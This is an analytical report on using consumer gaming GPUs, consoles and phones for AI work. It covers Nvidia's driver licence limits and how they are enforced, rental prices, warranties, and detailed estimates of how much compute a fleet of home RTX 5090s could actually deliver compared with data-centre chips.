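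A rental company breaks clause 2.7 by providing commercial hosting, and clause 2.8 if its servers are in a data center. Customers who install the driver themselves also have a licensing problem, because they don't own the card. A rental company can avoid these problems by buying data-center cards. Nvidia's separate licence for the data-center driver lets cloud companies supply it ready-installed to their customers (Nvidia, 2018).

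Networks of home PCs avoid the ban on data centers because the cards stay in their owners' homes. Owners who are paid to run strangers' programs are probably providing commercial hosting. Volunteers for a project like Folding@home are less likely to breach the licence because they aren't paid, but clause 1.1 covers only the user's "own use", which may not include a stranger's calculations.

### Enforcement

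Within weeks, Nvidia acted on the new clause by writing to Sakura Internet, which was renting out servers with TITAN X cards, a high-end model that the same licence covers. According to the translated notice, Nvidia considered it copyright infringement to download the new driver onto those servers, and asked Sakura to stop offering them. Sakura stopped taking new orders for the TITAN X servers on 21 December 2017 while it consulted experts, but continued to rent out servers with Nvidia's data-center cards.

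Nvidia's copyright argument seems reasonably strong in the US, though it could be contested. In a 2010 case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, a US appeals court ruled that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves something that copyright law reserves to the owner, such as copying. Clause 2.8 is written as a limit on scope, and installing a driver involves copying.

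A company that challenged the clause would face several obstacles. It would automatically lose the right to use the driver if it joined legal proceedings against Nvidia over it. Most disputes go first to an arbitrator, usually in private, unless the user opts out by post within 30 days, but Nvidia can go straight to court for an order to protect its copyright.

Nvidia said in 2018 that when it learned of unlicensed use, it would contact the user and look for a solution case by case. An undated thread on its developer forum, *GeForce Software Licence*, shows how confusing this was for smaller companies. The founder of a cloud startup asked whether the company could rent out GeForce cards, noting that LeaderGPU did so openly and belonged to Nvidia's startup program. The reply confirmed that data-center use broke the licence but didn't explain why LeaderGPU could continue.

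Some hosting companies no longer offer GeForce cards. The German company Hetzner once had servers with the GTX 1080, according to LowEndBox, but Hetzner's *Dedicated GPU Servers* lists only professional cards. The licence may not have caused that change. LowEndBox also quotes a user's complaint that one of the newer cards has a power limit of only 70 watts, compared with 180 for the GTX 1080.

### Renting a GeForce card today

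The RTX 5090 is widely available for public rental on the international market, although the Puro-2B team wrote in August 2026 that Nvidia's licence prevented this. TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* found three companies offering the card in November 2025, and Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* advertises two more options. *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) lists the card first among ten in-demand models on the rental marketplace Vast.ai. The claim may be closer to the truth in China, where the team works.

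The last column of this table uses the same H200 price as the earlier cost comparison, $4.00 an hour:

| Where to rent an RTX 5090 | Price per hour | BF16 rating per dollar, H200 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SaladCloud | from $0.25 | 3.4 |
| Vast.ai | from about $0.32 | 2.6 |
| Novita | $0.63 | 1.3 |
| Runpod, individual providers | $0.69 | 1.2 |
| Runpod, data centers | $1.39 | 0.6 |

The cheapest offers support the team's own estimate of $0.31 an hour. But at Runpod's data-center price, the RTX 5090 provides less rated computing power per dollar than an H200, and the full Puro-2B run would have cost about $31,000 instead of $6,900. The cheap offers also lack the fast network of the team's cluster.

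Many of these cards are clearly not in people's homes. Runpod states that its more expensive option runs in data centers. TechRadar describes a Vast.ai listing that combines an RTX 5090 with a server processor and 451 gigabytes of main memory. Unless these providers have separate permission from Nvidia, they are breaking the licence, and Nvidia could easily find their advertisements.

Salad, which runs SaladCloud, comes closest to pooling idle gaming PCs. Owners install its app and choose what to share and when. The app is meant to run while they are away from the computer, and Salad stops using a machine for outside work if other demanding programs leave too little capacity. TechRadar puts the network at more than 60,000 graphics chips, some of them in data centers. Salad's *The orchestration cloud* describes moving work to another machine whenever one becomes unavailable, which suits the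 independent tasks that home PCs handle best.

Owners can't earn much at these prices. A rental at $0.25 an hour leaves about $0.10 an hour for the owner and Salad to share after electricity costs at the typical US price, and nothing if electricity costs $0.40 per kilowatt-hour.

The licence has probably influenced large companies more than small ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out Nvidia's data-center and professional cards but not GeForce cards. They depend on Nvidia for large numbers of scarce chips, so they would risk far more in a dispute than a small rental company would. They also have practical reasons to prefer data-center chips, so it's hard to say how many GeForce cards they would install without the clause.

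### Modified cards in China

IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI work and data centers by fitting larger memory chips or changing the card's shape. One well-known conversion doubles an RTX 4090's memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest model that fits grows from 48 billion to 96 billion parameters, though the arithmetic units and their software limits stay the same.

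These cards are attractive in China partly because US export rules restrict them less tightly than data-center chips. IAPS lists the driver licence, the shape of the cards and the lack of support among the obstacles to using them in large numbers, but judges that a substantial engineering effort could overcome these problems. It estimated that data-center chips would be about three times as fast as consumer cards at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035.

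A licence clause can do little to stop a workshop or data center that doesn't expect Nvidia to sue. Withholding warranty service would not deter them much either, because replacing a card's memory already puts the warranty at risk.

### Warranty and missing server features

Nvidia gives a three-year warranty on the graphics cards it sells under its own name, including its version of the RTX 5090 (*Graphics Cards Warranty Information*). Using a card in a data center or commercial cluster voids the warranty. The warranty also doesn't pass to a second owner, so a company that buys these cards used gets no cover from Nvidia. Other manufacturers sell most GeForce cards and set their own warranty terms.

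Even the warranty for the DGX Spark, which Nvidia sells for AI work, has a similar exclusion. Nvidia describes the device as a "small-scale server" and voids the warranty for large-scale data-center use or use in commercial clusters.

Gaming cards can also be hard to fit in servers. The Nvidia-branded RTX 3090 took up three slots, too many for most rack servers. In September 2020 Gigabyte announced a two-slot version with a fan that blew hot air out of the back of the case. CRN's *Gigabyte Axes GeForce RTX 3090 TURBO, Disrupting Partner Server Plans* reports that Gigabyte discontinued it a few months later and that orders from universities and government laboratories were canceled. A researcher whose lab had been buying such servers said the shortage was causing the lab to miss conference deadlines.

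Nvidia doesn't promise to keep a GeForce model on sale, so a laboratory may be unable to replace a broken card with the same model a year later. Nvidia does guarantee continued supply of its data-center cards, and software companies test and certify their programs on them. Karl Freund, an analyst quoted by CRN, argues that these services account for part of the data-center cards' higher price, and that buyers who don't need them can save a lot of money with GeForce cards. One server seller told CRN that an A100 was only about 20% faster than an older RTX 2080 Ti but cost several times as much, though CRN doesn't say what the seller tested.

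### Consoles

GeForce owners who ignore the licence take a legal risk, but their software still works. A console, however, starts a program only if it has a digital signature that the console's maker created or authorized. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s, with a combined rating of over 800 million TFLOP/s, but their owners can't simply install a program that trains or runs a language model. Microsoft offers a developer mode on ordinary Xbox consoles that lets people run their own programs, though it limits what those programs can use.

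Sony used to be more open. When it launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, owners could install Linux on it, and researchers soon connected consoles into inexpensive clusters. The US Air Force built one from about 1,700 consoles. But Sony's software kept Linux from making full use of the graphics chip, so most of the computing power came from the main processor.

Sony left Linux support out of the slimmer PlayStation 3 it introduced in 2009. On 1 April 2010, citing security, it released an update that removed the support from older consoles too. A few months earlier, the hacker George Hotz had announced that he had used Linux to get around the console's protections. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online service and couldn't play newer games.

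Research clusters didn't need either, so they could keep running the old software. Replacing broken consoles became harder, because new ones no longer ran Linux. Sony later agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a lawsuit by US owners.

The company did allow one large computing project, Folding@home, which PlayStation 3 owners could run through an official program from 2007 to 2012. A console maker can therefore allow shared computing on its devices without opening them to all software. An AI network on today's consoles would need similar approval.

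### Phones

Phones are less restricted than consoles because ordinary apps can run AI models. The tests in the previous section included training and text generation on iPhones. But Apple controls which apps most iPhone owners can install, and its store rules forbid apps from running unrelated background work such as cryptocurrency mining. iOS also normally pauses an app soon after the user switches to another one. An app that lent the phone's computing power to strangers would therefore need Apple's approval and usually have to stay open on the screen.

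Apple also limits which parts of the chip an app can use directly. Apps can program the graphics processor, but they use the neural processor through Apple's software, which is mainly for running trained models.

Android phones are more open. Owners can usually install apps from outside Google's store, and BOINC has offered an Android version for years. Heat and battery life limit shared computing on these phones more than the maker's rules do.

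## A worked estimate of the usable share

One million gaming PCs with an RTX 5090 each have a combined advertised rating of 3.35 billion TFLOP/s, which looks like 1.7 million H100s. By the method that Epoch AI uses for data-center chips, they amount to 212,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1% of the 20 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts as sold by the end of 2025. The useful work they could do is far less than either figure suggests, and it depends on the task. A single formula combines the losses:

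usable throughput = number of devices × advertised rate × precision correction × share with enough memory × utilization × share of hours available × share that may and will take part

Utilization varies most between tasks. The other factors can stay the same for all of them, as long as every PC has an RTX 5090:

| Factor | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision correction | 1/16 | 1/16 | Dense BF16 peak instead of the advertised figure |
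| Enough memory | 100% | 100% | Assumes small models, or one slice of a large model per card |
| Hours available | 26% | 62% | The least available group in Javadi and colleagues' data; the average in Kondo and colleagues' |
| Taking part | 0.035% | 10% | BOINC's 700,000 devices among 2 billion computers; the most optimistic response rate Anderson cites |

The range for the share of owners who would take part is very wide. The high case assumes every owner hears about the scheme and Nvidia doesn't enforce its driver licence against people who lend their cards. On average, about 90 of the million PCs would be working at any one time in the low case, and 62,000 in the high case.

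### Losses that utilization already includes

Utilization already accounts for the time lost waiting for memory or other cards, copying offloaded data and repeating calculations, so multiplying by those losses again would count them twice. The *Puro-2B* run's 59% utilization on 96 cards already reflects an estimated 10% of the time spent exchanging gradients and another 9% lost to idle cards in the pipelines. Applying these losses again would wrongly reduce it to 48%.

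The hours factor is a separate loss from MFU, but restarts can be counted in both. The 18% MFU in the *Beam Model Technical Report* already includes the warm-up after restarts, so deducting the warm-up from the hours would count it twice.

The precision correction and the utilization must also refer to the same peak. An RTX 5090 generating text for one user with an 8-billion-parameter FP4 model does about 2.5 trillion useful operations per second. That is 0.15% of its dense FP4 peak, which is half the advertised figure, or 1.2% of its BF16 peak, which is a sixteenth of the advertised figure. Multiplying either utilization by its matching correction gives 0.07% of the advertised figure. Multiplying the 0.15% by the BF16 correction would give a result eight times too low.

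### Three tasks on one million RTX 5090s

In single-user inference, the same FP4 model used 0.7% to 1.2% of the BF16 peak, based on speeds that Javat and Kazakov measured with older and newer software.

**Training a small model within one machine.** Each PC trains its own model, so no data passes between homes. The high case is 92%, which *Quartet II* reports for a 1.1-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090. The low case is 51%, which *Asuka-FM* (2026) reports for training an image generator on an RTX 4090. Ordinary software does about as well as the low case on small language models. The speeds Schultheis and Alistarh measured for LLaMA-Factory imply about 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090.

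Training the image generator took 149 hours on one RTX 4090. The same job would take about 10 days on a home PC that is free 62% of the time, and about 24 days on one that is free 26% of the time.

**One joint training run of a large model.** Home PCs lack three things that centralized training relies on. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, lists them as fast links in a known arrangement, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

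The usable share depends heavily on how far software can reduce the traffic. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested eight A100s that shared the work on texts of 132,000 tokens. Without compression, training over links of 300 megabits per second was more than 20 times slower than over a 100-gigabit network, and finishing a model of only 800 million parameters would have taken over 150 days. The same slowdown would cut a run's utilization from 20–25% in a data center to about 1%, which serves as the low case.

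In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, combining less frequent exchanges, 4-bit gradients and overlapping communication with computation reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100. For a model the size of Puro-2B, that would shorten the exchange over a 1,000-megabit home connection from 64 seconds to 0.6 seconds. Over a 20-megabit connection, it would still take 32 seconds, eight times as long as one of the cluster's updates.

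The high case comes from a public dashboard that Pluralis, the company behind Agora, ran for the training of an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet. In May 2026, the dashboard listed 61 machines that together processed 4.27 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s of rated BF16 throughput. At 6 operations per parameter per token, this is an MFU of about 20%. That figure already accounts for the 37% "protocol overhead" listed on the dashboard, which is the gap between 4.27 and the 6.74 tokens per second per TFLOP/s that eight H100s in one place achieve.

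Most of these machines were not home PCs. Pluralis ran 92% of the computing power, and the average machine was rated at 466 TFLOP/s, more than twice the rating of an RTX 5090, so many must have had data-center chips or several cards. An earlier public run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model used more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards, according to Pluralis, but the high case would need 62,000 at once.

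Memory is less of an obstacle in a joint run because devices can split the model between them. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links, with participation open to anyone. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size needs 1,152 gigabytes, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a way to split a model into pipeline stages, with each device holding one stage and several devices holding copies of the same stage in case one drops out. This system trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026. Eight H100s at 40% MFU could do that much arithmetic in about 18 days, so the run tested the method at a scale well below that of large data centers.

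The next table shows how many times each loss reduces the advertised throughput. The smaller number is the high case.

| Loss | Single-user inference | Small model, one machine | Joint run of a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision correction | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Utilization | 85 to 140 | 1.1 to 2 | 5 to 100 |
| Hours available | 1.6 to 3.8 | 1.6 to 3.8 | 1.6 to 3.8 |
| Taking part | 10 to 2,900 | 10 to 2,900 | 10 to 2,900 |
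| Total | 22,000 to 24 million | 280 to 340,000 | 1,300 to 18 million |

In the high case, the fleet can use 0.36% of its advertised throughput for training small models, 0.08% for a joint run and 0.005% for single-user inference. The first share is nearly 80 times the last.

In the low case, the shortage of volunteers outweighs every other loss in all three tasks. Among machines already at work, the main loss in single-user inference comes from the tiny batch. In small-model training, it comes from the precision correction, which lowers the advertised figure to the card's real BF16 peak, because the card uses most of that peak. In a joint run, the links between machines reduce usable computing power by less than the precision correction if compression is good, and by far more without it.

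The last factor doesn't apply to owners who run a chatbot for themselves, because they don't need to join anything. If all million owners used their cards to generate text for half an hour a day, an average of about 21,000 cards would be in use at any moment, a third as many as in the high case. FLOP/s are also a poor measure of how useful the chatbot is to its owner. Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models tuned for benchmarks may be further behind in practice.

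### A realistic mix of cards

Most gaming PCs have much weaker cards. The mix below uses the memory shares from Steam's November 2026 survey, despite its measurement problems, and assumes one typical card for each memory size. The 1% for the RTX 5090 is a guess. The remaining 23% of PCs have less memory or a size not listed, and count as zero.

| Memory | Share of PCs | Typical card | BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, GB/s |
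|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35% | RTX 4060 | 30 | 272 |
| 12 GB | 21% | RTX 4070 | 58 | 504 |
| 16 GB | 17.5% | RTX 5060 Ti | 47 | 448 |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | RTX 4090 | 165 | 1,008 |
| 32 GB | 1% | RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 1,792 |

The average PC in this mix has a BF16 peak of 37 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 320 gigabytes per second, both about 18% of the RTX 5090's. Scaling by these ratings seems reasonable because Knoop and Holtmann found the RTX 5090 to be 3.5 to 4.6 times as fast as the RTX 5060 Ti at inference, and its rated bandwidth is 4 times as high and its rated BF16 peak 4.4 times as high. They also found that a second card in the same PC raised speed by only 14% to 57%, so it is better to count PCs than cards.

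Memory now also limits which PCs can take part. Training a 1.1-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 17.6 gigabytes before activations, so without memory-saving techniques only the 3% of PCs with 24 gigabytes or more can do it. Those PCs have 16% of the mix's rated throughput, because cards with more memory are usually faster. The memory factor should count throughput rather than PCs, so the low case uses 16%. The high case uses 38%, because recomputation and smaller optimizer states let the 16-gigabyte cards take part too.

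This table converts the results into the number of data-center chips that would do the same useful work. For training, the chips are H100s running at 40% MFU. For inference, each chip generates 18,370 tokens per second, the record Nvidia lists for a model of similar size. Reaching that speed requires large batches.

| Task | All RTX 5090, low | All RTX 5090, high | Realistic mix, low | Realistic mix, high |
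|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-user inference | 0.5 | 510 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Small model, one machine | 25 | 30,000 | 0.7 | 2,000 |
| Joint run of a large model | 0.5 | 6,600 | 0.1 | 1,200 |

The highest of these results is a seventh of the rated total of 212,000 H100-equivalents. In the high case, replacing the RTX 5090s with ordinary cards cuts the computing power usable for small-model training 15-fold, but cuts it less than 6-fold for the other two tasks. Small-model training loses more because it is the only task that trains a complete model on one card, which runs into the memory limit.

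### The same discount for data centers

The last table already counts H100s at 40% of their peak, because comparing a home card's useful throughput with a data-center chip's rated throughput would be unfair. A fair comparison would also account for chips still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million (60% to 80%) of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

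An H100's dense BF16 peak is a quarter of its advertised figure, which is for sparse 8-bit operations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median MFU of 13.7% for a later training stage with longer texts, which is a cautious low value, while 40% is a good result. Multiplying a quarter by the MFU and the share in operation gives 2% to 8% of the advertised throughput. This estimate leaves out hours when an installed chip has no job, for which there is no good figure.

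While training small models, an RTX 5090 has a usable share of 3% to 6% of its advertised FLOP/s, about the same as a data-center chip. After accounting for the hours that home cards work and the share of owners who take part, the home fleet's usable share is about 1/20 of the data center's if both are at their high values, and about 1/7,000 if both are at their low values.

In joint training, Pluralis's system reached 63% of the throughput per rated TFLOP/s that eight H100s in one place achieve. Single-user inference is harder to compare. The RTX 5090 uses a larger share of its BF16 peak than an H200 does when each serves one user, but a data center can usually combine many users' requests.

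### Comparison with the IAPS estimate

IAPS estimated that data-center chips would be about three times as fast as consumer cards at training large models in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Its study of US export controls also found that consumer cards offer three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar than data-center chips. The study is undated but probably from 2024, since it refers to GPT-5 as a future model and to the US budget for fiscal year 2025 as a request.

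IAPS simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035 under three scenarios, which differ in how much the buyers invest and how strictly the US enforces its rules. It based the speed penalty on a literature review and interviews with experts in distributed computing, so the factor of three is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

The ratio of three must be per chip, not per rated FLOP/s, because IAPS explains the gap mainly by the consumer cards' "lower theoretical performance and memory bandwidth", and a ratio per rated FLOP/s would already adjust for lower theoretical performance. Three also happens to be the ratio between the H100's BF16 peak and the RTX 4090's peak of 330 TFLOP/s with 16-bit accumulation. With the 32-bit accumulation that training normally uses, the ratio is six.

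Several tests from 2025 and 2026, two of them not discussed above, allow a rough check. *Asuka-FM* found the RTX 4090 almost twice as fast as the A40, a data-center card from 2020, although their BF16 ratings are similar. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight RTX 4090s with eight A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, at adapting existing models. With RoundPipe, the RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed that older programs achieved on the A800s.

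| Chips compared | Ratio of BF16 peaks | Ratio of useful speeds |
|---|---|---|
| A40 and RTX 4090, image generator | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A800 and RTX 4090, eight of each | 1.9 | at most 1.3 |
| L40S and RTX 4090, four of each, 14 billion parameters | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| A100 and RTX 3090, one of each, 7 billion parameters | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| H100 and RTX 5090, 2 billion parameters | 4.7 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| H100 and RTX 4090, 32 billion parameters | 6.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 |

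The A100 result, 128 TFLOP/s, comes from Yuan and colleagues' MegaTrain program. The last two rows are estimates. They assume 25% to 40% MFU for the H100. They also use the BF16 speed of four RTX 4090s in Schultheis and Alistarh's tests and the speeds of the two phases of the *Puro-2B* run. Most of the Puro-2B arithmetic was in FP8. In the team's own comparison, FP8 made a similar model 1.36 times as fast, so the estimate divides the run's speed by 1.36.

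The gaming cards had higher utilization, so the ratio of useful speeds is lower than the ratio of BF16 peaks in every row. Software explains part of this. Luo and colleagues cite a finding that an older program spent about 70% of its training time on communication between consumer cards. Their own program also made the A800s up to 1.47 times as fast on large models.

A factor of three fits the 32-billion-parameter row and looks too high for small models. None of these tests involved a large model on thousands of gaming cards, the case IAPS had in mind. The earlier estimate for a 32-billion-parameter model split across 24 RTX 5090s suggests an H100 would be 2.3 to 3.5 times as fast per chip, depending on how much communication overlaps with computation. So three still seems a fair estimate for 2025, at least for the H100 generation.

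The gap that IAPS expected for 2035 may already exist. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips at 18,000 to 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4 and about half that in dense FP4. The dense figure is 5.4 to 6 times the RTX 5090's dense FP4 peak. In BF16 the ratio is about twice as high, because of the accumulation limit. At the 34% MFU that Nvidia's engineers reached with DeepSeek-V3, a Blackwell chip would do 4.4 to 4.9 times as much useful BF16 work as each RTX 5090 did in the first phase of the *Puro-2B* run. The model in that run was much easier to train than DeepSeek-V3.

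The price advantage of consumer cards has held up less well. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives prices of $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 and $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100. At its launch price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 offers 2.6 to 3.2 times as much peak BF16 throughput per dollar as the H100 and 3.4 to 5 times as much as the A100. At $2,500, it offers only 2.1 to 2.5 times as much as the H100.

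IAPS was also describing cards that a single buyer collects and installs together, so the hours and participation factors hardly apply. If three such cards match one data-center GPU in a large training run, one million of them would do the work of about 330,000 data-center GPUs. One million RTX 5090s in people's homes would do the work of 6,600 H100s in the high case.
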